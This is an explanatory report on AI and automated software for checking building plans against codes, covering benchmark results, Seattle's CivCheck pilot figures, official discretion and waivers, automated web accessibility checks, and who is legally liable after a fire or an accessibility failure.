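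Models read the words on a drawing much better than its symbols. Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *AECV-Bench*. The best scores on questions about text reached 95%, but the models often counted the exact number of doors or windows on a floor plan only 40% to 55% of the time. Counting also depends on conventions. The researchers had to tell the models to count a double door as two doors and a French door as a window, and a fire code might well count them differently.

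Zhang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Facility Enumeration for Building Compliance Checking*, asked GPT-5 to count the emergency exit doors in each of 97 floor plans. It was right on 67% of them. When a separate program located the doors first, accuracy rose to 70%, which is only three more plans.

Newer models may do considerably better. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested whether 25 models could match photographs of a building with its drawings. The strongest did well, though results varied a lot. Matching photographs with drawings is a different task from finding an exit, but the results suggest that the scores from 2025 are already out of date.

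### Who interprets the code

Translating a rule into a form that software can apply is usually harder than comparing the rule with the design. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes translation as the most complex step. In older software, programmers coded each rule by hand. The results were consistent, but the rules were hard to inspect, and someone had to rewrite them whenever the building code changed. Some current systems keep the fixed rules and use AI only to read the plans. Others also use a language model to interpret the building code.

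Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, compared the two approaches by asking how much lighting power an energy standard allows for a 500-square-meter bank. When they looked up the answer in the standard, different language models gave 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 watts. The correct answer is 3,019. The larger models often took their figure from an appendix meant for a different calculation, probably because that appendix is discussed more in online examples. This kind of mistake is hard to spot because the number is plausible and comes from the right document.

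When a model instead passed the bank's details to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's checking program, it consistently got 3,019. But COMcheck can only check what its programmers have encoded, and it still needs the right inputs. Thresholds in the standard's metric and American editions don't match exactly. A threshold of 25,000 square feet in the American edition is 2,300 square meters in the metric one, about 240 square feet less, so a model that converts the units itself could put a building on the wrong side of the threshold.

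A third design has language models write the fixed rules in advance. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), who work for a Singapore government agency, had experts turn each of ten requirements into step-by-step logic and label the correct results on sample building models. Language models then wrote a checking program for each requirement and revised it, for up to 30 rounds, until its results matched the experts' labels. The finished program runs without the language model, so the same plans always get the same result, and an engineer can read the code.

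When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs, an average of 97.6% of their results were right on building models that weren't used to develop them. The score also counted anything a program overlooked as an error. GPT-5.4 Mini, a cheaper model, averaged about six points less but scored only 74% on fire-escape routes, a serious weakness that its average doesn't show. The researchers scored the best version each run produced, which raises all these figures slightly. Accuracy depended heavily on the experts' preparation. The four language models tested averaged 85% under the full procedure, but only 47% when they had the written logic and no sample buildings.

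| Study | Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kondratenko and colleagues | Answer questions about text on drawings | Best of ten models | Up to 95% |
| Kondratenko and colleagues | Count doors or windows exactly | Ten models | Often 40–55% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Count emergency exits exactly | GPT-5 | 67% |
| Anand and colleagues | Check fire-escape routes in a BIM | Program by GPT-5.5 | 100% of 43 items |
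| Anand and colleagues | Check ten requirements in BIMs | Programs by GPT-5.5 | 97.6% |

The results in the last two rows look so much better partly because the building models already had labels for parts such as doors and stairs, and experts had already interpreted the rules. A city that receives scanned drawings and a printed code has neither advantage.

Even a rule with exact dimensions needs interpretation. One of the Singapore requirements is that a parking bay be 2.4 meters wide and 4.8 meters long. Anand and colleagues list four reasonable ways to measure a bay in a digital model, such as using its recorded width or drawing the smallest rectangle around it. Each method fails on some bays, and none works when a column sticks out into the space. Experts who know what the rule is for usually can't read the geometry code, and the programmers who can may not know the rule's purpose.

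The program for motorcycle bays also contains a tolerance of five millimeters, so a bay 1.196 meters wide passes the check for a minimum width of 1.2 meters. This is harmless in a car park, and programs need some allowance for rounding. In a check on the width of an exit stair, the same tolerance would slightly relax a safety requirement without any council having decided to do so.

Experts also disagree about how to translate building rules into logic. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that when specialists translated the same rules, their versions had only about 37% of their terms in common. Some of the difference came from using different names for the same thing. Shi and colleagues trained a small model on Singapore's rules, and its program outlines were closer to the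 human-written ones than those of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, versions of the small model added an average of about 19 components per outline that weren't in the human-written one.

### Seattle's pilot

Seattle tested CivCheck, which Toronto also uses, on real permit applications between March and October 2025, and reported the results in its *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. CivCheck belongs to the first type of system, in which AI reads the plans and fixed logic checks them. The city wants applicants to use it before they apply, but in the pilot the vendor's employees loaded the applications and city staff looked at the results. The pilot covered only houses, townhouses and other small dwellings, because larger buildings come under a more complicated code.

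The first test checked whether applications were complete. The vendor set up 34 checks for problems such as missing forms, unsigned pages and floor plans without a scale, and ran them on 29 applications that city staff had already screened. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejection. CivCheck had no check for 35 of these and found 48 of the other 55 (87%), so it caught just over half of the total. It also flagged four missing land surveys that staff had waived.

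The second test was about whether the designs followed the code. It covered 57 applications, and the vendor configured 67 checks, though many of them won't have applied to every house. In all, CivCheck made 1,262 determinations, about 22 per application. It agreed with the reviewers on 91.7% of them. Another 6.4% were missed corrections, where CivCheck passed something that the reviewer wanted changed, and 1.9% were unnecessary flags, where it failed something that the reviewer approved. (The city calls a missed correction a "false positive", meaning a false pass. Readers used to fire alarms may take it to mean the opposite.)

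CivCheck agreed with the reviewers about 1,157 times, missed about 81 corrections and raised about 24 unnecessary flags. Missed corrections, the more dangerous error, were more than three times as common as unnecessary flags. If a city thinks a missed correction is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, it should want a system that raises more unnecessary flags and misses fewer corrections.

The 6.4% is also easy to misread as the share of violations that CivCheck missed. It is the share of all checks, including the many that were never in doubt. The share of needed corrections that it missed is

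share missed = missed corrections / all corrections that reviewers required

and the city doesn't give the bottom number. The table shows how much it matters.

| Checks on which reviewers required a change | Number of corrections | Share CivCheck missed | Agreement if a tool simply passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 | 64% | 90% |
| 20% | 252 | 32% | 80% |
| 35% | 442 | 18% | 65% |

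In the first row, a tool that did nothing would have agreed with reviewers almost as often as CivCheck did. The last row is probably closer to the truth. The city's list of common errors appears to draw on 12 applications for zoning and 18 for structure and safety, with an average of about eight errors per application. If each application had 22 checks, reviewers would have required a change on slightly more than a third of them, and CivCheck would have missed about one correction in six. This estimate is rough because the city doesn't explain how it chose those applications and may have picked faulty ones. Still, it is in line with the intake test, where CivCheck missed about one fault in eight.

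### What the reviewers' silence meant

Seattle measured how often its reviewers agreed with CivCheck in two ways. First, reviewers could leave feedback when they thought CivCheck was wrong. They did so on 86 checks, and the city counted the other 1,176 as agreement. Second, the city compared CivCheck's results with the reviewers' final decisions and found about 105 disagreements. So reviewers left no feedback on at least 19 results they disagreed with. People also stay silent because they are busy or haven't looked.

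The comparison with final decisions is the better measure. Reviewers did their normal review before they opened CivCheck, which should have limited its influence. But they could see its answers when they recorded their verdicts, and people tend to accept a machine's answer in that situation.

The vendor also adjusted the checks during the pilot to match how reviewers interpreted the code, and the city says this improved accuracy. The 91.7% figure is therefore an average over a changing system. The city reports no test of the final version on fresh applications. Such a test might have given a higher figure, or a lower one if some of the adjustments only suited the plans already tested.

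### Which checks concerned fire and access

Of the 67 checks, 14 cover fire and smoke protection, including smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms, and the walls and doors between dwellings. Another 13 cover getting out of the building, such as the size of bedroom escape windows and the width of stairs. The rest cover zoning, structure and ordinary room requirements.

Smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms were among the most common problems, each breaking the code in eight of the 18 applications in the city's sample. The pilot's results aren't broken down by requirement, so the 81 missed corrections could be mostly about alarms or mostly about front yards. A building department would need that breakdown to decide whether to rely on the tool.

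None of the groups of checks in CivCheck's Seattle pilot is about accessibility. The checks do cover the slope of ramps and the width of hallways, but both rules come from the part of the code about escape. Another check covers the space around toilets and basins, using the ordinary residential rule rather than the federal standard that gives a wheelchair user room to pull up beside the toilet. The omission is reasonable for a pilot about private houses, since the federal standard applies to buildings open to the public. But the pilot therefore provides no evidence about how well CivCheck would check a restaurant or a clinic.

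Madireddy and colleagues mention a machine-learning system that found accessibility problems, such as steep ramps, in digital building models with 95% accuracy. As in Seattle, an accuracy figure means little unless we know how many steep ramps there were to find.

### Results from other cities

Honolulu has used CivCheck for longer and reports larger effects. In Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, city and company officials say applications for one- and two-family homes fell from an average of 3.4 review rounds to 1.4, and from 73 days to 32.5. Applications that went through CivCheck needed 7.7 corrections on average, compared with 23.5 for those that didn't.

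None of these figures is an error rate, and some of the improvement may have causes other than the tool. Better-prepared applicants may have been more willing to use it. Honolulu also replaced its whole permitting platform, and the median wait for a new building permit fell by 40% in a year. Reviewers would record fewer corrections if the plans were better, but also if a clean report from the software made them look less closely, and the published figures can't separate the two.

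In Denver, an official told council members that cities using such tools had found "99% alignment with reviewer expectations", according to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract*. Seattle, one of the cities the official named, measured 92% and 87%. In March 2026, the council approved a five-year CivCheck contract for about $4.6 million. Flor Alvidrez cast the only vote against it, partly because local architects and developers doubted that AI could handle complicated zoning and unusual sites.

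The co-chief executive of Clariti, which owns CivCheck, told Stateline that the tool only checks facts and that planners have to catch its mistakes. Denver will have fewer planners to do that, because it has also cut its planning department from 310 budgeted positions to 251.

Austin chose a different vendor, Archistar, whose software Kingston also uses. The City of Austin describes its three-month pilot as successful, but its announcement gives no error rate. The software will first check plans for single-family homes. Austin is also working with Archistar and the International Code Council on automating checks against the International Building Code, which covers apartment buildings, offices and shops. This second pilot could provide much better evidence about exits and accessibility than anything from Seattle, if the partners publish the software's errors.

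More cities will probably follow, because the federal government is helping to pay. A housing law enacted in July 2026 provides $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting. HUD is also offering up to $3 million in grants for automated permitting systems, and cities including Syracuse, New York, and Mobile, Alabama, have applied. Harris County, Texas, has set aside $750,000 of its own money. Seattle's 2026 budget includes money from the city's construction and inspections fund for a further pilot, but in June the city was still exploring how to pay for tools like CivCheck. It has considered charging applicants who use the tool many times.

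### What faster review is worth

Seattle estimated how much time CivCheck could save if applicants fixed everything it found. With the pilot's checks, the median time to pass intake would fall from 54.5 days to 29, and the median time in plan review from 161 days to 146. If the tool could cover every intake check and remove a whole round of plan review, the medians would fall to 8 days for intake and 117 for plan review. Plan review would speed up less because about six teams work in parallel, so saving time for any team but the slowest doesn't get the permit issued sooner.

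Coverage also matters, because an applicant avoids a round of review only if the tool finds every correction that round would have produced. If a design needs eight corrections and a tool has a 90% chance of catching each one, it catches all eight only 43% of the time. The city therefore recommends starting with completeness checks, which have fewer requirements and are easier to write as logic.

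The benefit could still be large. A study of apartment projects that Los Angeles permitted between 2010 and 2022, described by Stateline, estimated that cutting approval times by 25% could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24%. If Seattle's two medians are added together, which gives only a rough estimate, the pilot's checks would cut the total wait by about 19%. New housing is also safer than most of what it replaces, so earlier permits might prevent some deaths as well as lower rents. Nobody has compared these gains with the harm from missed corrections.

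The saving in staff time is less persuasive. Denver receives close to 1,000 applications a month, so its contract costs about $77 per application. The same official said that saving even five to ten minutes on each would be a huge gain. At ten minutes each, the city would pay about $460 per hour saved. The contract makes more sense if it shortens applicants' waits or removes whole rounds of review.

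### Why agreement with reviewers is not safety

Seattle calculated all its accuracy figures by assuming that the reviewer was right. Reviewers make mistakes, since nobody can remember thousands of requirements, but the pilot had no way to count those mistakes. Some of the 24 flags classed as unnecessary may have been real violations that the reviewer overlooked.

Suppose 1,000 checks include 100 real violations, and the reviewers find 80 of them. If tools are scored on how often they agree with the reviewers, one that copied them exactly would score 100% and miss 20 violations. A perfect tool would find all 100 but score 98%, because the city would record the 20 violations the reviewers missed as unnecessary flags. If the vendor then tuned that tool to agree with the reviewers, it would become less accurate.

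A city could test for this by planting known faults. In *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya and colleagues had experts insert errors into real drawings, such as a note pointing to the wrong part, so the right answers were known without relying on a reviewer to spot the errors. A building department could narrow an exit or delete a smoke alarm on copies of old plans, then have the software and several reviewers check them without seeing each other's work. It would learn which faults each one misses and whether they miss the same ones, which matters because checkers who miss different faults catch more between them.

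The test should also weight faults by how dangerous they are. Measuring only agreement gives a slightly too wide garage entrance the same weight as a bedroom without an escape window, although only the missing window is likely to kill anybody. No check of drawings covers what happens after the building opens. In the Minnesota study, almost all the fire risk came from sprinklers that failed to release water, but a plan showing every sprinkler in the right place would still pass.

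## What happens to requirements that call for judgement

When Seattle ran CivCheck on applications that its staff had already screened, the software flagged four land surveys as missing that staff had waived. The software had applied the usual rule correctly, but staff had the authority to make exceptions. Building codes leave room for this kind of judgement in many places, mostly on purpose.

### Equivalent designs and waivers

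No code can list every safe way to build, so most codes let the building official approve others. The *2021 Seattle Residential Code*, which covers houses and townhouses, lets an applicant propose an "alternate", a different material or design that provides "at least an equivalent level" of strength, fire resistance, safety and other listed qualities. The official can also grant a "modification", which relaxes a requirement when following it involves "practical difficulties". A modification has to respect the code's "intent and purpose", but it only has to provide "a reasonable level" of those qualities.

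According to the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections' *Opportunities for Flexibility in the Building Code* (2022), staff consider the whole building, so a strong point can make up for a weak one, and they may take into account who will live there. They are more willing to grant modifications for existing buildings, where full compliance often costs too much for the benefit it brings. An official who grants one on those grounds is making the same kind of value judgement as a code council deciding whether to require a second stair, but for one building and usually without a figure for the value of a life.

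The applicant has to justify the request. The City of Seattle's *Code Modification or Alternate Request*, the form for buildings under the city's main building code, requires any architect or engineer in charge of the project to certify the proposal under seal. The form lists accessibility among the qualities to protect. The residential code's list leaves it out, so an official who relaxes a rule for a house doesn't have to make any finding about access.

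Other places word their waivers differently. Snohomish County Code's *30.50.126 Modifications* (2014), which applies just north of Seattle, allows a modification only if it "does not lessen health, accessibility, life and fire safety, or structural requirements". A stair slightly narrower than the code requires might count as reasonably safe in Seattle and still fail Snohomish County's test. Palmer Municipal Code's *15.04.020 Modifications* (2017), from a small city in Alaska, calls for "public safety secured, and substantial justice done". A vendor could give Snohomish County a stricter setting than Seattle's, but it is hard to see what setting would represent substantial justice.

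### Fire engineering

Some codes state a goal for the whole building and let engineers show that a design meets it. England's Building Regulations require means of escape "capable of being safely and effectively used at all material times". Official guidance gives standard ways to comply, but an engineer can instead calculate whether people would get out in time:

time needed = time to detect the fire + delay before people move + time to walk out

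The design works if residents can get out, with some margin, before smoke makes the route unusable. Suppose smoke fills a corridor after six minutes, the alarm sounds after one, residents wait two minutes before moving, and the walk takes a minute and a half. They need four and a half minutes, so they get out. If they ignore the alarm for four minutes, they need six and a half minutes, and some of them don't get out.

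Software can run thousands of these simulations, but someone has to choose how severe a fire to plan for, how large a margin to leave, and whose walking speed to use. A calculation that assumes everyone can take the stairs leaves out wheelchair users on upper floors, and the result would look the same whether that was an oversight or a decision.

The International Existing Building Code, a model code for work on older buildings, partly reduces equivalence to a calculation. One of its methods gives a building points for 21 safety features and adds them into three totals, for fire safety, escape and general safety. A building passes if each total reaches a minimum, so a good score on one feature can make up for a bad one on another. The Association for Preservation Technology's *Improving Rehabilitation Codes for Historic and Existing Buildings* (2025) recommends this little-used method partly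 because it can let an owner avoid installing new sprinklers.

A program could add up the points perfectly. The value judgements are in the table of points, which fixes how much of one protection makes up for the lack of another. A program could also stop users from applying the chapter on historic buildings with the wrong method. The chapter belongs to only one of the code's several methods, but according to the association many users apply it whichever method they have chosen. Another part of the code would be much harder to encode, because it limits some requirements for historic buildings to cases where the official sees a "distinct life safety hazard", and doesn't define the term.

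### Access duties

The vaguest wording is in the law on access to existing buildings. The U.S. Code defines "readily achievable" as "easily accomplishable and able to be carried out without much difficulty or expense". The statute, reproduced in Corada's *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990* (1990), lists factors to consider, including the cost of the work, the money available, the number of employees and the size of the business, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

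Some people who commented on the Justice Department's original rule asked for a number. According to its commentary in Corada's *What Makes Removal of a Barrier "Readily Achievable"?*, the department refused to set "any kind of numerical formula" because no single ceiling would suit such a variety of businesses. The department did use a number elsewhere in the same rule, capping the cost of accessible routes in alterations at 20%.

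When an owner alters a building, the federal standards excuse full compliance if it is "technically infeasible", meaning that it has "little likelihood of being accomplished". For example, it might require removing a load-bearing beam. The owner must still comply as far as is feasible. Feasibility is mostly an engineering question, so cost alone is no excuse. Britain's Equality Act requires service providers to take "such steps as it is reasonable to have to take" to avoid putting disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, which leaves a court to weigh cost, disruption and benefit.

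An automated plan checker would have trouble applying the "readily achievable" standard even if it read every drawing perfectly, because the drawings don't show whether the business can afford a ramp. Suppose a vendor sets the software to treat anything above 1% of yearly revenue as too expensive. For a café with revenue of $300,000, the limit is $3,000, so the software would not require a $5,000 ramp. A person handling the complaint might notice that the café had just spent $40,000 on a new counter, or that a portable ramp for a few hundred dollars would get most customers over the step.

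### The four surveys

A topographic survey maps the height and slope of the ground. Seattle normally requires one for a steep site, where building work can cause a landslide. In one of the four applications, the site was steep but all the work was inside an existing basement. The screener asked the city's geotechnical team, who deal with soil and slopes, and they agreed that the work was unrelated to the slopes.

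The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections' *Environmentally Critical Areas Exemptions, Relief from Prohibition on Development* (2025) provides for such cases in more than one way. Staff can waive a required document if the applicant shows that "complete submittals are not necessary to review the proposal". The rules for steep land also exempt interior renovation, as long as it doesn't enlarge the building's footprint or increase the impact on the slope. The pilot report doesn't specify which provision the staff used.

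A fixed check asks for a survey whenever the site is steep, which is roughly what CivCheck did. This is easy to predict and errs on the side of caution, but the owner of the basement pays for a survey that nobody will use. In the pilot this did no harm, because staff had already waived the survey. If applicants use the tool before they apply, as the city intends, a cautious homeowner may order the survey before meeting the official who would have waived it.

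The city could add an exception for interior work that leaves the outline of the building unchanged. The software would then get this basement right, but it would also exempt an owner who lowered the basement floor by two feet and dug beside the foot of the slope, since that is also interior work within the same outline. The written exemption handles this case because it depends on whether the work increases the impact on the slope, but the exception was supposed to avoid that question. More exceptions would help only up to a point, because ten yes-or-no facts about a site can combine in 1,024 ways, and the software has to read each fact correctly from the drawings.

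A language model has an advantage over a list because it could compare the project description with the purpose of the survey and conclude that a survey was pointless, even if nobody had written an exception for basements. But it might rely on an applicant's description of the work as "interior remodel only" and miss the digging shown on a structural drawing. It might also answer differently if the applicant described the same work in other words, as models did in the tests of moral and financial questions above. There seems to be no published test of language models on waivers like these, so the last row of the table is a guess.

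| Approach | Basement remodel, no digging | Basement remodel that lowers the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | Asks for a survey nobody needs | Asks for a survey, rightly |
| Fixed check with an exception for interior work | Asks for nothing, rightly | Misses the danger |
| Language model | Probably asks for nothing, rightly | Depends on whether it notices the digging |

The screener asked an engineer, which none of these approaches does by default. A language model could do the same if the city instructed it to refer every possible exemption on steep ground to the geotechnical team. The engineers would then not have to search for these cases, but would still decide them. This seems the best use of a model here, because wrongly waiving a survey could lead to a landslide, which is worse than making an owner pay for a needless one.

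The City of Seattle calls the four flags errors and says that further tuning of the checks would reduce them. It also suggests letting through applications that pass most but not all of the checks. That would make sense only if the city also chose which checks an applicant may fail, since a missing survey could matter far more than a missing north arrow.

### From the counter to the configuration

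If the vendor tunes the survey check to match the four waivers, a screener's decisions about four sites become a rule for every site in the city. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the same change in Dutch government offices. Officials there used to decide each student's grant personally, and they often knew the students. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions, and each step they took over forced the office to standardize the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

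The discretion had moved to the system's designers, who had to decide what the law's vague terms meant. Each decision applied to every student. An administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way in 1990. Before then, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system the fine was fixed, and the law no longer allowed a reduction.

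Bovens and Zouridis expect automation to go furthest where a law has an "if this, then that" structure, and to have much more trouble where the law only lists interests to weigh. The 20-foot limit in Washington's draft has the if-then structure, unlike "readily achievable". The danger is that someone will turn a list of interests into a condition because the software needs one, as with the café's 1%.

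When CivCheck's vendor adjusted its checks to fit the Seattle reviewers' interpretations, it was making choices about what the code means, and nobody outside the project took part. A bad choice in a configuration does more damage than a single reviewer's bad decision because it affects every application. It is also easier to find and correct, provided that somebody looks. If 30 reviewers each have a slightly wrong idea of when to waive a survey, the city has to correct every one of them, whereas it only has to correct a configuration once.

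The usual safeguard is a hardship clause, which lets a person ask an official to override the program's answer because of circumstances the program doesn't cover. Bovens and Zouridis recommend one. Seattle's waivers already serve this purpose, and one architect interviewed for the pilot had only one worry about the software, which was "access to a person that can help us override in unique cases". The safeguard works only for people who know they can ask, as an experienced architect does, and someone building their first garage may take the software's flag as final.

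### How consistently officials decide

Officials do not always see the point of a rule, so it would be a mistake to compare software with an official who does. The Dutch grant officials sometimes decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. A student with the same income who came by bus would presumably have got the grant.

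Those are anecdotes, but other fields have measured how much judgements differ. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared American immigration judges and found that in the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Some of that gap could come from differences between the cases. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test that avoided this problem by having an insurance company's underwriters price identical cases. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55% of their average, while the company's executives had expected about 10%.

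Neither study is about buildings, and a reviewer measuring a corridor has less freedom than an asylum judge. Deciding whether to grant a waiver is much closer to what the judge does. Seattle's officials say they consider past decisions when they make new ones, but under the residential code the official "may, but is not required to" record that a modification was approved. Without a record, nobody can tell whether the city treats similar houses alike. Snohomish County and Palmer both require a record. Seattle's cheapest improvement may be to write down every waiver and the reason for it, which doesn't require AI.

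Software with fixed rules gives identical applications identical answers, which matters a great deal to people who have had to deal with a prejudiced official. Seattle's report claims that more consistent review would reduce the potential for bias, though the pilot didn't measure bias. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. A plan checker that covers the survey rule but not the grounds for waiving it also covers only part of the decision.

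The basement also shows a limit of consistency. The fixed check treated it exactly like a new house on the same slope because the software checked only one feature, which the two shared, and did not account for the difference that mattered.

### Making requirements less subjective

After the pilot, the City of Seattle concluded that it had to make its requirements and processes "clearer and less subjective". Much of this is overdue. While configuring CivCheck, the project team sometimes found it hard to say which applications needed which documents. Such ambiguity makes applicants guess, without giving reviewers any useful discretion, and a wrong guess can delay an application by a month. One architect's "number one request" was a list of the conditions that trigger each requirement. Clear conditions help newcomers most, because experienced architects have already learned what each reviewer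 wants. Clear conditions also give the public specific rules to object to.

Human review can also be rigid. A homeowner told the city that a contractor had to measure every tree on the property, although the trees were at the far end and nobody planned to remove any. Better conditions for when trees must be measured would have avoided this work, with or without software.

Removing vagueness from a requirement is a loss when the vagueness served a purpose. To replace "a reasonable level of safety" with a number, a city must choose one strict enough for the worst building, which burdens all the others, or one that suits most buildings and is dangerous in a few. The city accepts that it can only simplify rules that protect lives so far. But it also notes that simpler codes would be easier to automate, and this could gradually influence which rules survive. A council might then drop a requirement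 for the bad reason that software can't check it, rather than because it does little good.

Automation can also make a code stricter in practice, without any change to its text, by flagging small departures that reviewers would let go. The councils that wrote the rules may have counted on that leniency. A developer told the city that a tool "perfectly regulating everything" could add paperwork without changing the homes that get built. But some small departures matter, such as a missing smoke alarm, so catching them could save lives. Either way, stricter enforcement changes the balance between cost and safety, and a city ought to decide on that change openly.

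### What software finds on websites

People have more experience with automated accessibility checks on websites than on buildings. The usual standard for websites is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of technical criteria for making pages usable by disabled people. Some criteria, such as the contrast between text and background, are easy to measure, but others need judgement. For example, a program can easily detect that a picture has no description for blind users, but it is harder to tell whether a description is useful.

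In 2017 Britain's Government Digital Service built a web page with 142 deliberate accessibility faults and ran automated checkers on it. The best checker found about 40% of the faults, and none of them found 29%. Deque, a company that sells testing software, later counted nearly 300,000 faults from its own audits and reported that automated tests had found 57%. The figures differ partly because Deque's count included repeated faults. Real websites repeat a few common faults many times, such as pale text, and software is good at finding those. The faults on the British page were deliberately varied. Current language models can judge a picture's description much better than the checkers of 2017 could, so 40% and 57% are probably both too low for the best tools now.

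One company, accessiBe, claimed to have solved the problem with a plug-in called accessWidget. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, the company claimed that one line of code would make a website meet 30% of the guidelines immediately and that AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement offering this for $490 a year.

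In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It said the plug-in had in some cases failed to make basic parts of a page accessible, such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused accessiBe of presenting paid-for articles as independent reviews. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the commission approved the final order on April 22, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settles With accessiBe For Misleading Statements About WCAG Compliance* (2025). The order bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has the evidence. Fredrikson adds that scores of accessiBe's customers have been sued over inaccessible websites.

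The order is about advertising and doesn't ban automated tools. accessiBe also promised to repair websites, which is a bolder claim than checking them. Still, a vendor of plan-checking software could be tempted to make a similar promise, and a city buying the software could ask for the same evidence.

Websites and buildings both have some criteria that software can measure and others that depend on whether a person can use them. A ramp, for example, can have the right slope but lead to a door that staff keep locked. In most other ways, websites are easier to check. Software reads a page's code directly, while a plan checker often has to work out from a drawing which lines are doors. A website's owner can test the finished product every night and correct a fault the same day. Plan review happens before the building exists, and if a checker passes a toilet room that is six inches too narrow,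 the owner may later have to move a wall.

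## Who is legally liable after a fire or an exclusion

Suppose an architect in Washington State designs a six-story apartment building with one stairway and a café on the ground floor. The code requires the wall around the stairway to hold back a fire for two hours, but the drawings show a one-hour wall. The front door, which serves both the café and the apartments, has a clear opening of 30 inches, but federal accessibility rules require 32. The city's AI system passes both items, the building official approves the plans, and the builder follows them. Three years after the building opens, a fire burns through the wall into the stairway and kills a resident. The same month, a man in a wheelchair tries to enter the café and can't get through the door.

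Nobody appears to have sued over an AI plan review yet, so the answers have to come from older cases about architects, builders and cities. The resident's family would mostly claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to show that a defendant owed the resident a duty of care, broke it, and so caused the death. The visitor would rely on civil-rights law, which usually doesn't require proof that anyone was careless.

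### The designer, the builder and the owner

The architect is the easiest party to hold liable. Architects and engineers seal their drawings to certify that they prepared or supervised the work and take professional responsibility for it. Drury, an engineer who used to chair Florida's engineering board, calls it a "common misconception" that a permit relieves the designer of responsibility for violations the reviewers overlooked. Florida's rules treat a lack of due care as negligence. Deliberately leaving out a requirement, perhaps at a client's request, can be misconduct. An engineer who discovers a violation after the permit is issued still has to correct the design, get a formal interpretation of the rule, or obtain a waiver.

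A permit issued under the International Building Code likewise doesn't authorize any violation of the code. A designer works on a building for months and a reviewer sees it for a few hours, so if approval transferred responsibility, designers could submit doubtful details and hope the reviewer missed them. A pass from an AI system should count for even less than a permit. An architect who ran the plans through a city's tool before applying might offer the clean report as evidence of care, but a court would expect an architect to know how long a stairway wall has to resist fire.

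An architect's seal doesn't guarantee a perfect building, so the family would have to show that a competent architect wouldn't have made the mistake, which looks easy here. They would also have to show that a two-hour wall would have saved the resident, which may not be easy. If the stair door was open and smoke killed her within ten minutes, a two-hour wall wouldn't have saved her.

A builder who followed sealed drawings has a fairly good defense, unless the mistake was so obvious that a competent builder would have questioned it. The builder loses this defense if the drawings showed a wall with a two-hour fire rating and the crew left out a layer of board. Canadian builders can also be liable before anyone gets hurt. *Winnipeg Condominium v. Bird Construction* (1995), a defective cladding case described on UBC Wiki, allowed a later owner to recover the cost of making a dangerous building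 safe.

The owner must take reasonable care of the stairway and other shared areas, but may not have been careless about a fault hidden inside a wall if a licensed architect designed it. The family would probably sue the owner anyway, because owners usually have insurance, and the owner would then try to recover the money from the architect. Washington bars most claims against designers and builders that arise more than six years after they substantially complete a building, but this rule doesn't protect owners in possession of the building. If the fire had happened in the tenth year, the owner might have been the only one of the three the family could still sue.

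The International Code Council would almost certainly pay nothing, since its code required the stronger wall. American courts disagree about whether organizations that write standards owe a duty to the public. In 1996, New Jersey's Supreme Court held a blood bank association liable to a man who caught HIV from a transfusion, because the association had failed to recommend a screening test. But negligence law rarely holds anyone liable for the value judgement in a rule itself. Governments are generally immune from claims over the rules they choose to adopt, and if Washington had decided that one hour was enough, the family would have had a much weaker case against everybody, even if a second hour would have saved the resident.

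### The city in the United States

An American city has two main defenses, immunity and the public duty doctrine. Immunity protects it from a lawsuit even if it did something wrong. Under the public duty doctrine, officials who enforce a law owe their duty to the public as a whole, so no individual can sue when they enforce it badly. *The Public Duty Doctrine* (Kelley, 2014) traces the doctrine to an 1856 Supreme Court case in which a sheriff had failed to help a man whose workmen were holding him hostage over unpaid wages. The doctrine became much more important after states began to give up their immunity in the 1940s, because it gave them another way to defeat the same claims.

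Minnesota's Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a deadly motel fire in 1972. The victims argued that the city had let the owner remodel the motel in violation of the city's building code. The court answered that a permit fee isn't an insurance premium, and that inspections don't make the city a guarantor of every building. Washington's Supreme Court held in 1988 that the duty to comply with the code rests on builders, developers and permit applicants.

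Courts make exceptions, including one for people who dealt directly with an official, received an explicit assurance and relied on it. The dead resident never spoke to the building official, so this exception wouldn't help her family. An applicant who received a "likely compliant" result for a design from a city's software might have a better argument, although the word "likely" would weaken it.

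Another exception in Washington covers officials who actually know of a violation, have a duty to act and don't. In *Halvorson v. Dahl* (1978), the state's Supreme Court let a widow sue Seattle over a hotel fire, because the city had allegedly known for years that the building broke its housing code. AI could make this exception more important, because it can flag violations in reports that officials never open. Nobody at the city would know about a violation the software missed, but if the software had flagged it in an unopened report, a victim's family could argue that the city knew. No court seems to have decided whether a flag that nobody read counts as knowledge.

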